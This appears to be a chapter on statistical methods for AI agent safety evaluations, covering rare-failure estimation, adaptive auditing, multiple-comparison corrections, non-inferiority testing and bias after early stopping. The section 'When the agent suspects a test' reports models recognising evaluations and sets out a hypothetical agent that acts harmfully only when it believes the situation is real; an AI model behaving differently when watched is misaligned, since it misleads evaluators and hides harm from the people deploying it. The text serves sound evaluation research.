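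Splitting has a clearer advantage when the definition of a failure changes. Liu and colleagues lowered the toxicity score at which an output counted as a failure and reused the old samples. The true rate under the wider definition was 2.9 in 10,000. Estimates made by grouping outputs by their internal activations were within about 2% of this, whereas two methods that steer the model toward the original failure gave only 1.1 and 1.2 in 10,000. Those methods had rarely sampled the milder outputs that now counted as failures.

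*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) tests splitting on the activations of models with one to four layers, for events with probabilities as low as one in a billion. The method works on artificial activations drawn from a fitted distribution, so it is unbiased only to the extent that this distribution matches the real one. For the rarest events, the importance-sampling methods in the comparison often found no failures and returned an estimate of zero.

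Nazeri and colleagues compute a complementary lower limit on the harm rate, which needs no statistical confidence level. They search for harmful outputs and add up the model's exact probabilities for the different ones they find. If the total is 0.0003, the harm rate is at least 0.0003, however poorly the search worked. The total leaves out harmful outputs that the search missed, so a low total cannot show that a model is safe.

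### Robots and long episodes with tools

A robot's risk often depends on the starting situation, such as the terrain or a push from outside. An evaluator can choose dangerous situations more often and weight each result by P/q, the situation's normal probability divided by its probability of selection. *Policy-Level Recursive Self-Improvement for Embodied AI with a Criticality World Model* (He, Tian and colleagues, 2026) uses a learned risk score to choose situations this way, and reserves a fixed share of the selection for sampling at the normal probabilities. A share of 10% keeps every weight at or below 10, which prevents extreme overestimates, but reweighting cannot account for situations missing from the sample.

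He and colleagues used the method to collect training data, and their systems failed 59% to 67% less often in walking and object-handling tasks. This training gain does not show how many trials the method would save in estimating a failure rate. Evaluators of language-model agents could use the same idea when they control the scenario, for example by simulating hostile customers more often than they occur in real use.

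Altering the agent itself is much harder over a long episode. The importance weight is a product of one factor per token, so if the two models' probabilities differ by 1% in the same direction at each of 1,000 tokens, the weight changes by a factor of about 21,000. Yang and colleagues tested outputs of at most 50 tokens. The evaluator also needs the token probabilities and the ability to change the model, which outside testers of commercial models often lack. The tools' replies don't affect the weight if the tools respond the same way to both versions of the agent, because their probabilities then cancel from the ratio.

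Splitting requires a copy of the whole environment at each restart. Copying is feasible for files in a virtual machine, but not for a live website or an email that the agent has already sent. Episodes restarted from the same copy share their early history, so 100 continuations of one unusual episode provide far less information than 100 separate episodes.

Cost is the other obstacle. Yang and colleagues trained each altered model on 38,400 outputs, which would cost $3.8 million per model at $100 an episode. For most long agent tasks, choosing risky scenarios and splitting at a few well-understood stages are probably the only affordable versions of these methods.

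### Adaptive auditing

An auditor often wants to know whether an agent has any serious weakness, rather than how often it fails overall. Random sampling is a slow way to find out. If a weakness affects 5% of cases, only about five of 91 random episodes will involve it. Auditors therefore look where they suspect a weakness, choose each case in light of earlier results and stop when they have seen enough. Zhou, Vossler and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees*, show what auditors can prove with such a search.

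They define a failure mode as a group that contains at least a set share of all cases, 5% in their experiments, and on which the system's average score falls below a threshold. They then test two opposed null hypotheses:

- The model's null is that no failure mode exists. Rejecting it means that the auditor has found evidence of one.
- The auditor's null is that, within a budget of m cases, the auditor's search will settle on groups below the threshold and stay there. Rejecting it means that the system has passed this particular audit.

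Both tests use e-values. Suppose the required accuracy is 85% and the auditor bets that accuracy in the chosen group is only 60%. Each error multiplies the stake by 0.40/0.15 ≈ 2.67, and each correct answer multiplies it by 0.60/0.85 ≈ 0.71. Four errors in a row raise a starting stake of 1 to about 51, which exceeds the 20 needed to reject the null hypothesis at α = 0.05. The auditor may switch groups after any result because, under the model's null hypothesis, every group of the required size has an accuracy of at least 85%, so the bet is never favourable.

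The test of the auditor's null bets the opposite way, so correct answers raise the stake. It starts only at case m, because Zhou and colleagues prove that no valid test can do better than chance before then. The auditor might still find the weakness with the remaining cases. Each test can use the full 5% because the two null hypotheses cannot both be true.

A fixed bet on 60% works poorly if the true accuracy in the group is very different, or if the auditor needs many cases to find the group. Zhou and colleagues therefore also tried bets that adjust to the observed error rate, and bets that divide the initial stake among different starting times so that early failed guesses don't use it all up. Combining the two gave the most statistical power.

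One experiment simulated a system's answers to 448 science questions, with lower accuracy in chemistry. An automated auditor did not know the subject labels, but it used the text of the questions to learn where errors were likely. It found the weakness more often than auditors that spread their questions evenly or chose them in advance. An auditor that knew the weak group from the start could reach a decision after 15 to 25 questions, which would cost at most $2,500 at $100 an episode.

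They also audited a language model that extracts social information, such as housing problems, from clinical notes. The model agreed with human annotators in 88% of cases overall, but agreement ranged from 58% to 100% across 28 categories, and 11 categories fell below the 83% threshold. The auditor learned to concentrate on the weaker categories.

In the science experiment, the less capable auditors often passed systems with a real failure mode because their searches had not found it. Zhou and colleagues prove that a pass shows general robustness only if the auditor would eventually find any failure mode that exists, and only as the budget becomes very large.

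A targeted search also cannot give an average failure rate. If the auditor of the clinical notes chose every case from the worst category, it would see about 58% agreement, compared with 88% overall. Importance weights could correct this if every case had some chance of being chosen and the auditor had recorded the probability for each. A person following hunches usually does neither. An evaluator who wants both to find failures and to estimate their average rate should set aside some episodes for a random sample and calculate the average from those alone.

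### When the agent suspects a test

All these methods estimate how an agent behaves under test conditions. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists as a limitation that the company's models may recognize evaluations more often than it believes. According to Help Net Security, suspicion of being tested appeared more often in Mythos 5.2's output than in that of other recent Claude models, and Anthropic says this makes the model's behaviour in real use harder to predict.

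Suppose an agent acts harmfully in 5% of episodes when it believes the situation is real, and never when it suspects a test. If it suspects a test in 90% of evaluation episodes but never in real use, the evaluation measures a harm rate of 0.5%, a tenth of the true rate. With 10,000 episodes, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.4% to 0.6%, and adding more episodes would only narrow it around the wrong value.

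Evaluators can build scenarios from records of real use, which may give the agent fewer reasons to suspect a test. Developers can also keep measuring harm after release. Comparing episodes in which the agent mentions a test with those in which it doesn't may reveal part of the effect of suspicion on its behavior, but an agent can suspect a test without saying so.

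## Testing several safety metrics at once

An evaluator who has paid $100 to see whether agent B finishes a task can also record whether it deleted files by mistake, exposed a password or exceeded its spending limit. The extra measurements cost little, but testing each one adds another chance of a false positive. If five independent tests each use a 5% significance threshold and the agents don't differ on any metric, the chance of at least one false positive is 1 − 0.95⁵ ≈ 23%. With twenty tests, it is 64%.

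The family-wise error rate is the chance of at least one false positive among a declared set of tests, called a family. The false discovery rate is the expected share of false positives among the differences that the evaluator declares, with the share counted as zero if the evaluator declares none. An evaluator who declares twenty differences, one of them false, has made a family-wise error, but only 5% of the declarations are wrong.

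### Declaring the family

Testing five metrics on four agents at three checkpoints (versions of a model saved at different points in training) requires 60 comparisons with a reference agent, and five looks at each would make 300 tests. A group-sequential design already corrects for the repeated looks, which leaves 60 comparisons to correct for. Whether all 60 belong in one family depends on the claim. If four teams each decide whether to release their own agent, each agent can have its own family of 15. If the developer will announce that at least one of the four is safer than the reference, all 60 belong together, because a positive result in any of them could lead to the announcement.

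Physicists have the same problem when they search for new particles. Grosso, Rodríguez-Benítez and Lyons (2026), in *The Look-Elsewhere Effect in Searches for New Physics*, point out that a result may look remarkable to a student who runs one analysis but not to the head of a laboratory that runs hundreds. When the ATLAS experiment found the Higgs boson, correcting for all the masses it had searched increased the p-value by a factor of about 100. Grosso and colleagues don't think there is one correct family of tests, but they insist that investigators state which one they used.

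*Revealing Side Effects of Using Style Features on Conversational Agents* (2026) follows this advice. It reports 2,496 tests in 16 groups of 156, one for each combination of model and domain, and corrects each group separately. That is reasonable for conclusions about one model in one domain. But if no real effects existed and the groups were independent, the chance of at least one false positive across the 16 groups could be as high as 56%.

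The family should also include tests that the evaluator would have reported if the results had been different. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026) warns that when analysts choose the metric, the cutoff or the subset after seeing the data, the effective number of tests is much larger than the number they report. The simplest protection is to name one main metric in advance. According to guidance published by TGA (2024), Australia's medicines regulator, multiplicity is not a problem in a trial when investigators define the primary variables beforehand and treat all the secondary ones as supportive. Under this approach, however, a surprising result on a supportive metric is only a reason to run another evaluation.

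### Three corrections on one set of results

Suppose an evaluator compares A and B on five kinds of harmful act and gets the p-values below, sorted from smallest to largest. Each correction sets its own thresholds.

| Harmful act | p-value | Bonferroni | Holm | Benjamini–Hochberg |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading private files | 0.004 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Deleting files by mistake | 0.011 | 0.01 | 0.0125 | 0.02 |
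| Exceeding the spending limit | 0.032 | 0.01 | 0.0167 | 0.03 |
| Exposing a password | 0.038 | 0.01 | 0.025 | 0.04 |
| Switching off a log | 0.300 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Differences declared | | 1 | 2 | 4 |

The Bonferroni correction divides α by the number of tests. With five safety metrics and an α of 5%, each metric has a significance level of 1%. The chance of at least one false positive is then at most the sum of the five separate chances, 5 × 1% = 5%, however the metrics are related.

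With five metrics, Holm's procedure compares the smallest p-value with Bonferroni's threshold, α/5, and the rest, in increasing order, with α/4, α/3, α/2 and α. It stops at the first p-value above its threshold. Dividing by four is enough at the second step because, if the first difference is real, at most four null hypotheses can be true. If the first difference is a false positive, further ones don't change the family-wise error rate, which is the probability of at least one false positive. Holm's procedure has the same guarantee as Bonferroni and never declares fewer differences.

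The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure controls the false discovery rate. It finds the largest rank k at which the p-value is at most k × α / 5, and declares every difference up to that rank. Here k is 4, so the spending-limit difference is declared even though its p-value of 0.032 is above the threshold for its own rank, 0.03. If all five null hypotheses were true, 5 × 0.04 = 0.2 p-values would fall below 0.04 on average. Four did, so about 0.2 / 4 = 5% of the declarations should be false.

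This guarantee requires the tests to be independent or positively related in a certain way. Safety metrics may be neither, for instance if an agent that touches fewer files also leaves more logs switched off. The stricter Benjamini–Yekutieli version works however the tests are related, but it divides the thresholds by 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + 1/5 ≈ 2.28 and would declare only the first difference significant.

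Controlling the false discovery rate suits a developer who screens hundreds of metrics and will follow up on any that look different, but it gives weaker protection for a single public claim. *Nobody Puts Bonferroni in a Corner* (Schultzberg, 2026) reports simulations in which one metric had a large real effect and the rest had none. Benjamini–Hochberg with a 5% target produced at least one false positive about 9% of the time.

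Stricter significance thresholds require more episodes. Testing the success rates of A and B at α = 0.01 replaces 1.960 in the sample-size formula with 2.576, which raises the number of episodes per agent from 91 to 135 and the cost from $18,200 to $27,000.

### Metrics from the same episodes

The Bonferroni correction can be stricter than necessary when metrics overlap. In *AISafetyBenchExplorer*, Solanke (2026) catalogues 195 AI safety benchmarks and finds that some report several "sibling" metrics, computed from the same agent runs with slightly different formulas. If five metrics always agree, they amount to a single test, and the ordinary threshold of 1.96 is enough.

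Resampling can measure the overlap among the metrics. The evaluator shuffles the labels "A" and "B" among the episodes, keeping all the metrics from one episode together, and records the largest z among the five metrics. After thousands of shuffles, the evaluator sets the threshold for every metric at the value that only 5% of these maxima exceed. If the agents attempted the same tasks, the evaluator swaps labels only within each task.

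The gain over Bonferroni is small unless the metrics are very highly correlated. For five metrics with a correlation of 0.5 between each pair, the threshold falls from 2.576 to about 2.51, which saves about 4% of the episodes. In another simulation by Schultzberg, eight metrics all had the same modest real effect. When the metrics were uncorrelated, Bonferroni detected at least one effect 78% of the time, and Hommel's method, which is more powerful, did so 80% of the time. At a correlation of 0.95, the rates were 27% for Bonferroni and 37% for Hommel's method. In Spotify's own experiments, the typical correlation between metrics was close to zero.

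Resampling helps in a different way when failures are rare. Suppose only three of 182 episodes exposed a password. Even if all three were from B, Fisher's exact test would give a p-value of 0.25, so this metric cannot produce a false positive. Bonferroni still assigns it a fifth of α, while a procedure that shuffles the labels and records the smallest exact p-value each time effectively leaves it out of the correction.

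Arawjo compared eleven ways of handling multiple comparisons for the evalstats package. The simulations involved 3 to 20 models on one metric, not one model on several metrics. The table gives averages over samples of 15 to 1,000 items. Power here means the chance of showing that the best model differs from every other model.

| Method | Family-wise error, pass or fail | Power, pass or fail | Power, scores from 0 to 1 |
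|---|---|---|---|
| Bonferroni | 2.3% | 21.0% | 39.3% |
| Holm | 2.3% | 21.9% | 40.5% |
| Shaffer | 2.3% | 22.8% | 41.6% |
| Romano–Wolf | 3.5% | 22.8% | 41.5% |
| Benjamini–Hochberg | 2.5% | 26.0% | 45.5% |

Benjamini–Hochberg's error rate looks safe here because the simulations measured it with no real differences present, and in that case the procedure also controls the family-wise error rate. The Romano–Wolf procedure combines resampling with Holm's step-by-step approach. Shaffer's procedure improves on Holm's by using logical relations between the hypotheses. In pairwise comparisons of three models, for example, if X and Y differ, then Z cannot equal both, so at most one of the two remaining null hypotheses can be true. File deletions and password leaks have no such logical relation, so for separate metrics like these Shaffer's procedure is the same as Holm's.

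Arawjo recommends Romano–Wolf for 30 or more items and Shaffer's procedure for fewer. On real benchmark data with 10 items, Romano–Wolf's error rate reached 7.8%. Arawjo also recommends Shaffer's procedure whenever any group has fewer than five cases of its rarer outcome, which is true of most safety metrics in a small agent evaluation. The two methods had nearly identical power, so always using Shaffer's procedure, the safer of the two, sacrifices little power.

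### When every test must pass

Corrections such as Bonferroni are meant for cases where one significant result is enough to act on, but release decisions often require B to be acceptable on every safety metric.

The usual tool is a non-inferiority test, which checks whether a new agent, B, is worse than a reference agent, A, by less than a margin set in advance. The null hypothesis is that B's harm rate exceeds A's by at least the margin. Suppose the margin is 5 percentage points, and A causes harm in 15 of 299 episodes and B in 17 of 299. B's rate is 0.7 points higher, with a standard error of 1.8 points, so z = (5 − 0.7) / 1.8 ≈ 2.4. This exceeds 1.96, so B passes at a one-sided α of 2.5%. Failing to find a significant difference would be much weaker evidence of non-inferiority, because a small enough evaluation almost never finds one.

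If both agents cause harm in 5% of episodes, 80% power with a 5-point margin requires 299 episodes per agent, or $59,800. A 2-point margin requires 1,865 per agent, or $373,000. The wider margin is cheaper but can allow a serious increase in harm. For example, a rise from 1% to 5% is within 5 points but means five times as many harmful episodes. Small increases can also add up over several releases. If each new version only has to be within 5 points of the last, the harm rate could rise by almost 20 points over four releases, so the evaluator should keep comparing new versions with one fixed reference.

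Schultzberg, Ankargren and Frånberg (2024), in *Risk-aware product decisions in A/B tests with multiple metrics*, prove that α needs no correction when every non-inferiority test has to pass. Suppose B is truly unacceptable on password leaks. It can be released only if it passes the password test, which happens with probability at most α. Requiring it to pass the other tests too can only lower its chance of release. This holds for any number of metrics and any correlation between them.

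Requiring B to pass every test reduces power. If B is acceptable on four independent metrics and each test has 80% power, B passes all four only 0.8⁴ ≈ 41% of the time. With ten metrics, it passes them all about 11% of the time. Dividing the permitted 20% chance of a miss by the number of tests guarantees at least 80% power overall. With four metrics, each test then needs 95% power, which raises the sample in the example with a 5-point margin from 299 to 494 episodes per agent.

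Many rules combine both kinds of metric. Spotify releases a change only if at least one success metric improves and every "guardrail" metric passes a non-inferiority test. For two success metrics and ten guardrails, Schultzberg and colleagues test each success metric at α/2 and each guardrail at α. Dividing α by all twelve metrics would make the success tests far too strict.

Schultzberg adds that if a success metric has truly improved and a guardrail passes by mistake, releasing the change is still correct. This reasoning does not apply to safety, because releasing an agent that completes more tasks but also leaks more passwords is harmful. A password test with α = 0.05 would pass such an agent up to 5% of the time. An evaluator who finds this rate too high should lower α for that test, regardless of how many other metrics there are.

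### When any alarm can block

Some evaluators presume the opposite and release the agent unless a test shows that it is significantly worse. The chance of a false alarm then grows with the number of tests. *Recipes for Calibration Checks in Safety-Critical Applications* (2026) calculates that ten independent tests at the 5% level have roughly a 40% chance of at least one false alarm, or slightly less if the tests share samples. Schultzberg and colleagues therefore divide the allowed false-alarm rate among all such tests.

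Correcting for multiple tests can hide harm. Suppose agent A exposes passwords in 4% of episodes and agent B in 12%, and each runs 91 episodes. A one-sided test at the 5% level detects the difference about 64% of the time. Correcting for ten metrics lowers the level to 0.5%. This reduces the chance of at least one false alarm for a harmless agent from 40% to 5%, but it also reduces the chance of detecting the difference in password exposure to about 29%.

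Strict thresholds are justified in particle physics because a false discovery is very damaging and a missed particle can be found later. With agents, missing a problem is usually the worse error, as with the safety stops described earlier. In *Safety Analyses*, a personal view, Hofner (2020), a biostatistician at a German medicines regulator, reports that regulators mostly discuss drug safety data descriptively, using clinical reasoning and little formal statistics. This is nearly unavoidable for very rare harms, because no affordable number of episodes gives a formal test much power.

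A compromise is to screen every metric without correction, then confirm any alarm on independent data. Grosso and colleagues recommend this for searches that look for anything unusual. In the password example, the evaluator could run 91 new episodes per agent for any metric that raises an alarm and retest that metric at 5%. A harmless agent would fail both rounds at most 10 × 0.05 × 0.05 = 2.5% of the time. The two rounds would catch the leaking agent 0.64² ≈ 41% of the time, compared with 29% under the Bonferroni correction. About 40% of harmless agents would need the second round, which costs $18,200. For a severe harm, the developer should hold the release until the second round is complete.

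### Testing in a planned order

Choosing the order of the tests in advance also lets an evaluator avoid dividing α among them. In fixed-sequence testing, the evaluator tests each metric at the full 5% level, but only if every earlier result was significant. The chance of any false positive is at most 5%, because one can occur only if the first true null hypothesis in the sequence is rejected.

If the evaluator had happened to choose the order in the table of five harmful acts, the first four differences would all have been declared significant. If the log metric had come first, its p-value of 0.30 would have ended the testing with no difference declared significant. The method works well when the evaluator has a good idea beforehand of which differences are largest.

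Gatekeeping applies the same principle to groups of tests. FDA's *Multiple Endpoints in Clinical Trials* (2022) places primary endpoints, which determine whether a trial met its objectives, ahead of secondary ones. The evaluator may require every test in the first group to succeed before moving to the next, in which case each can use the full α, or only one, in which case the tests have to share it. In an agent evaluation, if capability is tested first and B turns out to be no more capable, the evaluator can make no formal claim about safety. Putting the non-inferiority tests for safety first prevents the evaluator from claiming a capability gain for an agent that failed them.

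Graphical procedures generalize both ideas. The evaluator draws each hypothesis as a node with a share of α, and arrows show where that share goes if the hypothesis is rejected. Suppose the success rate starts with 4% and file deletions with 1%, and each passes its whole share to the other. If their p-values are 0.03 and 0.04 respectively, the success rate is significant at 4%. Its share then moves to file deletions, which are significant at the full 5%. Holm's procedure, which is equivalent to starting with 2.5% each, would have found neither significant. The evaluator has to fix the shares and arrows before seeing the results, because otherwise they could choose the graph to suit the results.

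### Interim looks at several metrics

Testing more metrics and looking at the data more often both raise the overall false positive rate. A simple solution is to split α, the allowed false positive rate, among the metrics and give each metric its own spending function, which divides its share of α among the looks. Schultzberg recommends this because information can accumulate at different speeds for different metrics. Four days into an online experiment, for example, Spotify may have nearly all the data on users' first day but none on their second week.

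Suppose an evaluator wants to make separate claims about agents A and B on success, file deletions and password leaks. The plan is 120 episodes per agent, with an interim look after 60. Each metric gets a third of the 5% error rate, or 1.67%, and an O'Brien–Fleming-type spending function. A script scores success and deletions immediately, so half the information on those metrics is available at the first look. People have to read the logs to find password leaks, and by then they have finished only 36 episodes per agent, or 30% of the planned 120.

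| Metric | First threshold | First result (A, B) | First z | Final threshold | Final result (A, B) | Final z |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Successes | 3.39 | 25, 44 of 60 | 3.51 | 2.40 | not needed | not needed |
| Episodes with deletions | 3.39 | 8, 2 of 60 | 1.98 | 2.40 | 16, 4 of 120 | 2.80 |
| Episodes with leaks | 4.37 | 2, 1 of 36 | 0.59 | 2.39 | 6, 4 of 120 | 0.65 |

The evaluator can declare B more successful at the first look. Stopping there would save $12,000, but it would leave both safety questions open, so the evaluation continues. At the end, B also deletes files less often. The result for leaks is inconclusive, so it doesn't show that the agents are equally safe.

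The early look had little chance of settling the safety questions. Even if all ten episodes with deletions had been A's, z would have been 3.30, short of 3.39. The normal approximation is also rough with counts this small, so exact tests would be better.

A graphical procedure can recover some power by passing α from one metric to another, and in 2013 Willi Maurer and Frank Bretz showed how to do this in a group-sequential trial. When B wins on the success metric, that metric's 1.67% can be split between the two safety metrics. This raises each to 2.5% and lowers the final threshold for deletions from 2.40 to about 2.25.

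### Combining e-values

E-values make it easier to combine metrics that the evaluator checks after every episode. The average of several e-values is also an e-value, even when the metrics are dependent, because the expected value of an average is the average of the expected values. Multiplying e-values is not safe when the metrics come from the same episodes, because if five metrics all recorded the same event, the product would count that event five times.

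Suppose the evaluator bets on five safety metrics and the stakes reach 60, 55, 12, 0.8 and 0.3. Their average is 25.6, which exceeds 1 / 0.05 = 20, so at α = 5% the evaluator can conclude that B is better on at least one metric, but can't tell which one. Testing each metric separately with a Bonferroni correction would require a stake of 5 / 0.05 = 100, which none has reached.

The e-BH procedure, which Ruodu Wang and Aaditya Ramdas published in 2022, identifies the individual metrics on which B is better while controlling the false discovery rate. For m metrics, it finds the largest k for which the k-th largest e-value is at least m / (kα). With five metrics and α = 0.05, the thresholds are 100, 50, 33.3, 25 and 20. The second-largest stake, 55, is above 50, so the evaluator declares B better on the top two metrics.

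If the procedure declares k differences, each false one contributes 1/k to the share of false declarations. Its e-value e is at least m / (kα), so 1/k is at most αe/m. Under the null hypothesis, e averages at most 1, so each metric contributes at most α/m on average, and the expected share of false declarations across all m metrics is at most α. Unlike the proof for Benjamini–Hochberg, this proof requires no assumption about how the metrics are related. The evaluator can also stop all the bets at any time, provided each bet is fair given everything recorded in earlier episodes, not just the results for its own metric.

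### What published evaluations do

*A Virtuous AI is an Existential Risk* (2026) compares three models on ten agentic safety scenarios, with at least 240 responses per model in each scenario, and states that it does not correct for multiple tests. In a scenario about payroll deductions, two models had rates of 4.1% and 9.3%, with a p-value of 0.016. Comparing three pairs of models on ten scenarios takes 30 tests, so the Bonferroni threshold would be 0.0017 and this difference would not be significant. The difference between 4.1% and the third model's 70.7% still would be. For the overall comparison, the paper sensibly treats the ten scenarios as the observations, instead of counting thousands of responses as independent.

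*Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (2026) applies Holm's procedure to eight comparisons, and seven remain significant. The paper acknowledges that the eight were chosen after the results were available. The correction therefore does not account for other comparisons that might have been chosen had the results been different.

### The case against correction

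Critics of correcting for multiple metrics argue that the evidence about password leaks should not depend on whether the evaluator also counted deleted files. Correction seems to penalize thoroughness, since an evaluator who adds metrics loses power on all of them, while one who publishes each metric separately loses none. A developer could also abuse correction by adding twenty irrelevant alarms to five important ones, which would reduce the significance level of each from 1% to 0.2% and make real harm harder to detect.

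The objection is persuasive when each metric informs a separate decision, or when a metric serves as an alarm and a miss is worse than a false alarm. It is much weaker when a developer can claim that B is "safer" based on whichever metric came out best, because the number of metrics then affects how often the claim is false.

The choice of correction can change many decisions. Schultzberg applied different corrections to 1,840 comparisons at Spotify. Without correction, 32.3% of the changes qualified for release, compared with 23.1% under Bonferroni and 27.7% under Holm. The true effects are unknown, so these figures don't show which releases were mistakes. He defends Bonferroni partly because it gives a simple interval for every metric. With five metrics, each gets a 99% interval, and the chance that all five intervals contain their true values is at least 95%. Intervals that match Holm's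 procedure often give no useful limit for the metrics found significant.

He also cites an estimate that about 70% of the effects tested in a large set of online experiments were truly zero, which makes false positives common among significant results. Small updates to an agent may also have few real effects, but agents from different generations often differ on many metrics, so a strict correction mostly reduces power when comparing them. Publishing the uncorrected p-values for every metric, including the unfavourable ones, lets readers apply the correction that suits their own decision.

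## Estimates and reporting after an early stop

The tests and corrections described so far limit how often an evaluator declares a difference that does not exist, but they do not ensure that the estimated size of a real difference is accurate. An evaluation that can stop early for success tends to stop when the agent has been lucky, so its estimate is too high on average.

### A two-look example

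Suppose an evaluator tests whether agent B succeeds more than half the time. If the first five episodes all succeed, B passes and the evaluator stops. Otherwise B runs five more episodes and passes only if at least nine of the ten succeeded. An agent with a true success rate of 50% has a 1/32 chance of passing at the first look. It can pass at the second look only if it succeeds in four of the first five episodes and all of the next five, which has a probability of 5/32 × 1/32. The false positive rate is therefore 3.6%, and the test is valid at a one-sided α of 5%.

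B's true rate is 70%, so its evaluation has a 0.7⁵ = 16.8% chance of stopping early, with an observed rate of 100%. In the other 83.2% of evaluations, the observed rate averages 67.0%, because this group excludes those that began with five straight successes. The average over all evaluations is 72.5%, a bias of 2.5 percentage points, but the bias among evaluations that stopped early is 30 points.

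Larger designs have the same problem. To win at the first look of Pocock's design, after 36 episodes per agent, B must lead A by about 10 successes, or 28 points. The true difference is 20 points, so every win for B at that look overstates it. B wins then in roughly 29% of evaluations, with an average observed difference of 33 points. The O'Brien–Fleming design stops at its first look only about 3% of the time, but the observed difference then averages 48 points.

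### Three corrections and what they cost

Suppose the evaluation stops at Pocock's first look with 16 successes for A and 28 for B. The difference is 33 percentage points, with a standard error of 11.5. There are three common ways to adjust such a result.

A repeated confidence interval uses the test's threshold, here 2.289, as its multiplier instead of 1.96. There is at least a 95% chance that every look's interval contains the true difference, even if the evaluator ignores the stopping rule. In this design, the intervals are 17% wider than ordinary ones. Under O'Brien–Fleming thresholds, they are 77% wider at the first look and only 2% wider at the last. This method does not change the estimate itself.

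Stagewise ordering ranks every possible result by the strength of its evidence for B. A win for B at the first look ranks above any win at the second, whatever the observed differences. The evaluator then finds the true difference that would give a 50% chance of a result ranked at least as high as the observed one. This estimate is median-unbiased, which means it is equally likely to be too high or too low. The limits of the 95% confidence interval are the true differences that would make this chance 2.5% and 97.5%.

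A conditional estimate is the true difference that best explains the observed result when compared only with evaluations that stopped at the same look. It directly addresses the overestimation that occurs when a result that is high by chance triggers an early stop, but it discards the information that stopping provides about the true difference.

| Method | Estimated difference | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
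| Ordinary | 33 points | 11 to 56 |
| Repeated confidence interval | 33 points | 7 to 60 |
| Stagewise ordering | 33 points | 11 to 56 |
| Conditional on stopping at the first look | 19 points | −38 to 55 |

Stagewise ordering makes no adjustment here because no earlier look could have stopped the evaluation. It has more effect at later looks. If B led by 15 successes after 72 episodes per agent, the adjustment would lower the estimate from 20.8 to about 19.8 points and widen the interval by about 7%, from 5–37 points to 2–36 points.

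The conditional estimate is close to the true 20 points in this example, but it is very unstable. If B's lead were 14 successes instead of 12, the estimate would rise to 34 points. If the lead were 10, just enough to stop, the normal approximation would give an absurd −60 points. For most evaluations, it is more useful to report the stagewise estimate with a repeated confidence interval and state that the evaluation stopped early. The conditional interval is still worth calculating because it shows how imprecisely 36 episodes per agent measure the size of the difference.

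### Clinical trials that stopped early

*Stopping randomized trials early for benefit and estimation of treatment effects* (Bassler, Briel and colleagues, 2010) compared the relative risks in trials that had stopped early for benefit with those in full-length trials of the same 63 questions. Relative risk is the risk of a bad outcome with the treatment divided by the risk without it. On average, the relative risk in the stopped trials was 0.71 times that in the full-length trials (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 0.77). If the relative risk in full-length trials were 0.80, it would typically be 0.57 in the stopped ones, so a 20% reduction in risk would appear as a 43% reduction.

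For 39 of the 63 questions, the full-length trials together showed no significant benefit. The largest gaps occurred when the stopped trial had recorded fewer than 500 events, such as deaths. The size of the gap did not depend on whether the trial had a formal stopping rule, as one would expect if the rules controlled false positives but not the estimates.

In a published reply, Berry, Carlin and Connor denied that early stopping substantively biases estimated effects. (Berry and Connor worked for a company that designs adaptive trials.) The main argument for this position is that the bias largely disappears when trials that stopped early are pooled with those that did not. In 1,000 repetitions of the two-look example, about 168 evaluations stop early, with 840 successes in 840 episodes. The other 832 have about 5,570 successes in 8,320 episodes. Together they have about 6,410 successes in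 9,160 episodes, or 70%, which is B's true rate.

The example also shows why comparing stopped trials with full-length ones can exaggerate the bias. The same agent produced both groups, but their averages differ by 33 points (100% and 67%). If some of the full-length trials could also have stopped early, their estimates were somewhat too low, and the ratio of 0.71 includes that error too.

The reply is convincing for someone who combines many evaluations, provided that all of them are public and larger ones are given more weight. It is little help to a developer with a single evaluation that stopped early. How much to shrink that result depends on how common large differences are. Liu and Garrison (2022), in *Overestimation of benefit when clinical trials stop early*, simulated a million trials to estimate the exaggeration and had to assume what share of drugs have a very large effect. An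 evaluator can express a similar assumption as a prior. If true differences between successive agents are centred on zero with a standard deviation of 10 points, the 33-point result shrinks to about 14 points. If the standard deviation is 20 points, it shrinks to 25.

### Reporting the best of many

Choosing the best of several candidates inflates the estimate in a similar way, even if every candidate runs the planned number of episodes. If eight configurations of an agent all succeed half the time and each runs 20 episodes, the best observed score averages 66%. The FDA's draft guideline on adaptive designs warns that this effect, often called the winner's curse, also occurs when investigators choose a treatment by an early measure that predicts the main outcome. An evaluator who picks a configuration by its checkpoint scores halfway through should therefore also expect its final success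 rate to look too high.

*Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) studies this problem for developers who use a benchmark to search for better prompts or programs. It separates two questions: which configuration scored highest on the tasks used in the search, and how well a configuration would perform on new tasks, on average, if the developer repeated the whole search with the same budget and deployed whatever it returned. Developers can answer only the first question from the winner's score.

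Their method, SIREN, starts after the search has ended:

1. The evaluator freezes a shortlist of configurations and sets aside tasks that the search did not use.
2. The evaluator splits these tasks at random into a scoring part and a held-out part.
3. Scores on the first part determine a weight for each configuration, and the weights are then applied to the scores on the second part.
4. The evaluator repeats this for many splits and averages the results.

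A bootstrap that randomly reweights tasks gives the confidence intervals. It accounts for how each task affects both the choice of weights and the held-out scores, without repeating the search. In experiments with eleven open-weight models on MMLU-Pro, the winner's score could be too optimistic, and correcting it could change the conclusion about whether a tuned configuration beat the default.

SIREN estimates a weighted average of the shortlisted configurations' performance, rather than the performance of the winner alone. In the main experiments, a configuration with score s gets a weight proportional to eˢ. Two configurations that score 0.7 and 0.5 get weights of 55% and 45%, so the result is close to a plain average of the shortlist. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that this target can differ from the performance of the configuration that a search returns. A sharper rule would put nearly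 all the weight on the better configuration, but their proofs require weights that change smoothly with the scores. The proofs also require a large number of tasks.

With 20 long tasks, it is simpler to rerun the chosen configuration on fresh tasks. In the example with eight configurations, the search costs $16,000 and 20 fresh episodes of the winner cost $2,000. The expected fresh score is the true 50%, with a standard error of 11 points. The evaluator should report this score alone, because pooling it with the original 20 episodes would bring back half of the bias.

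### How trials limit discretion

Correct formulas help little if investigators can choose the rules after seeing the results. *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* (Patra and Jha, 2026) cites a comparison of psychology articles in which the first hypothesis was supported in 96% of ordinary articles but only 44% of Registered Reports. Journals accept Registered Reports on the basis of a plan, before any results exist. Researchers may prefer Registered Reports for riskier hypotheses, so advance planning probably doesn't explain the whole gap.

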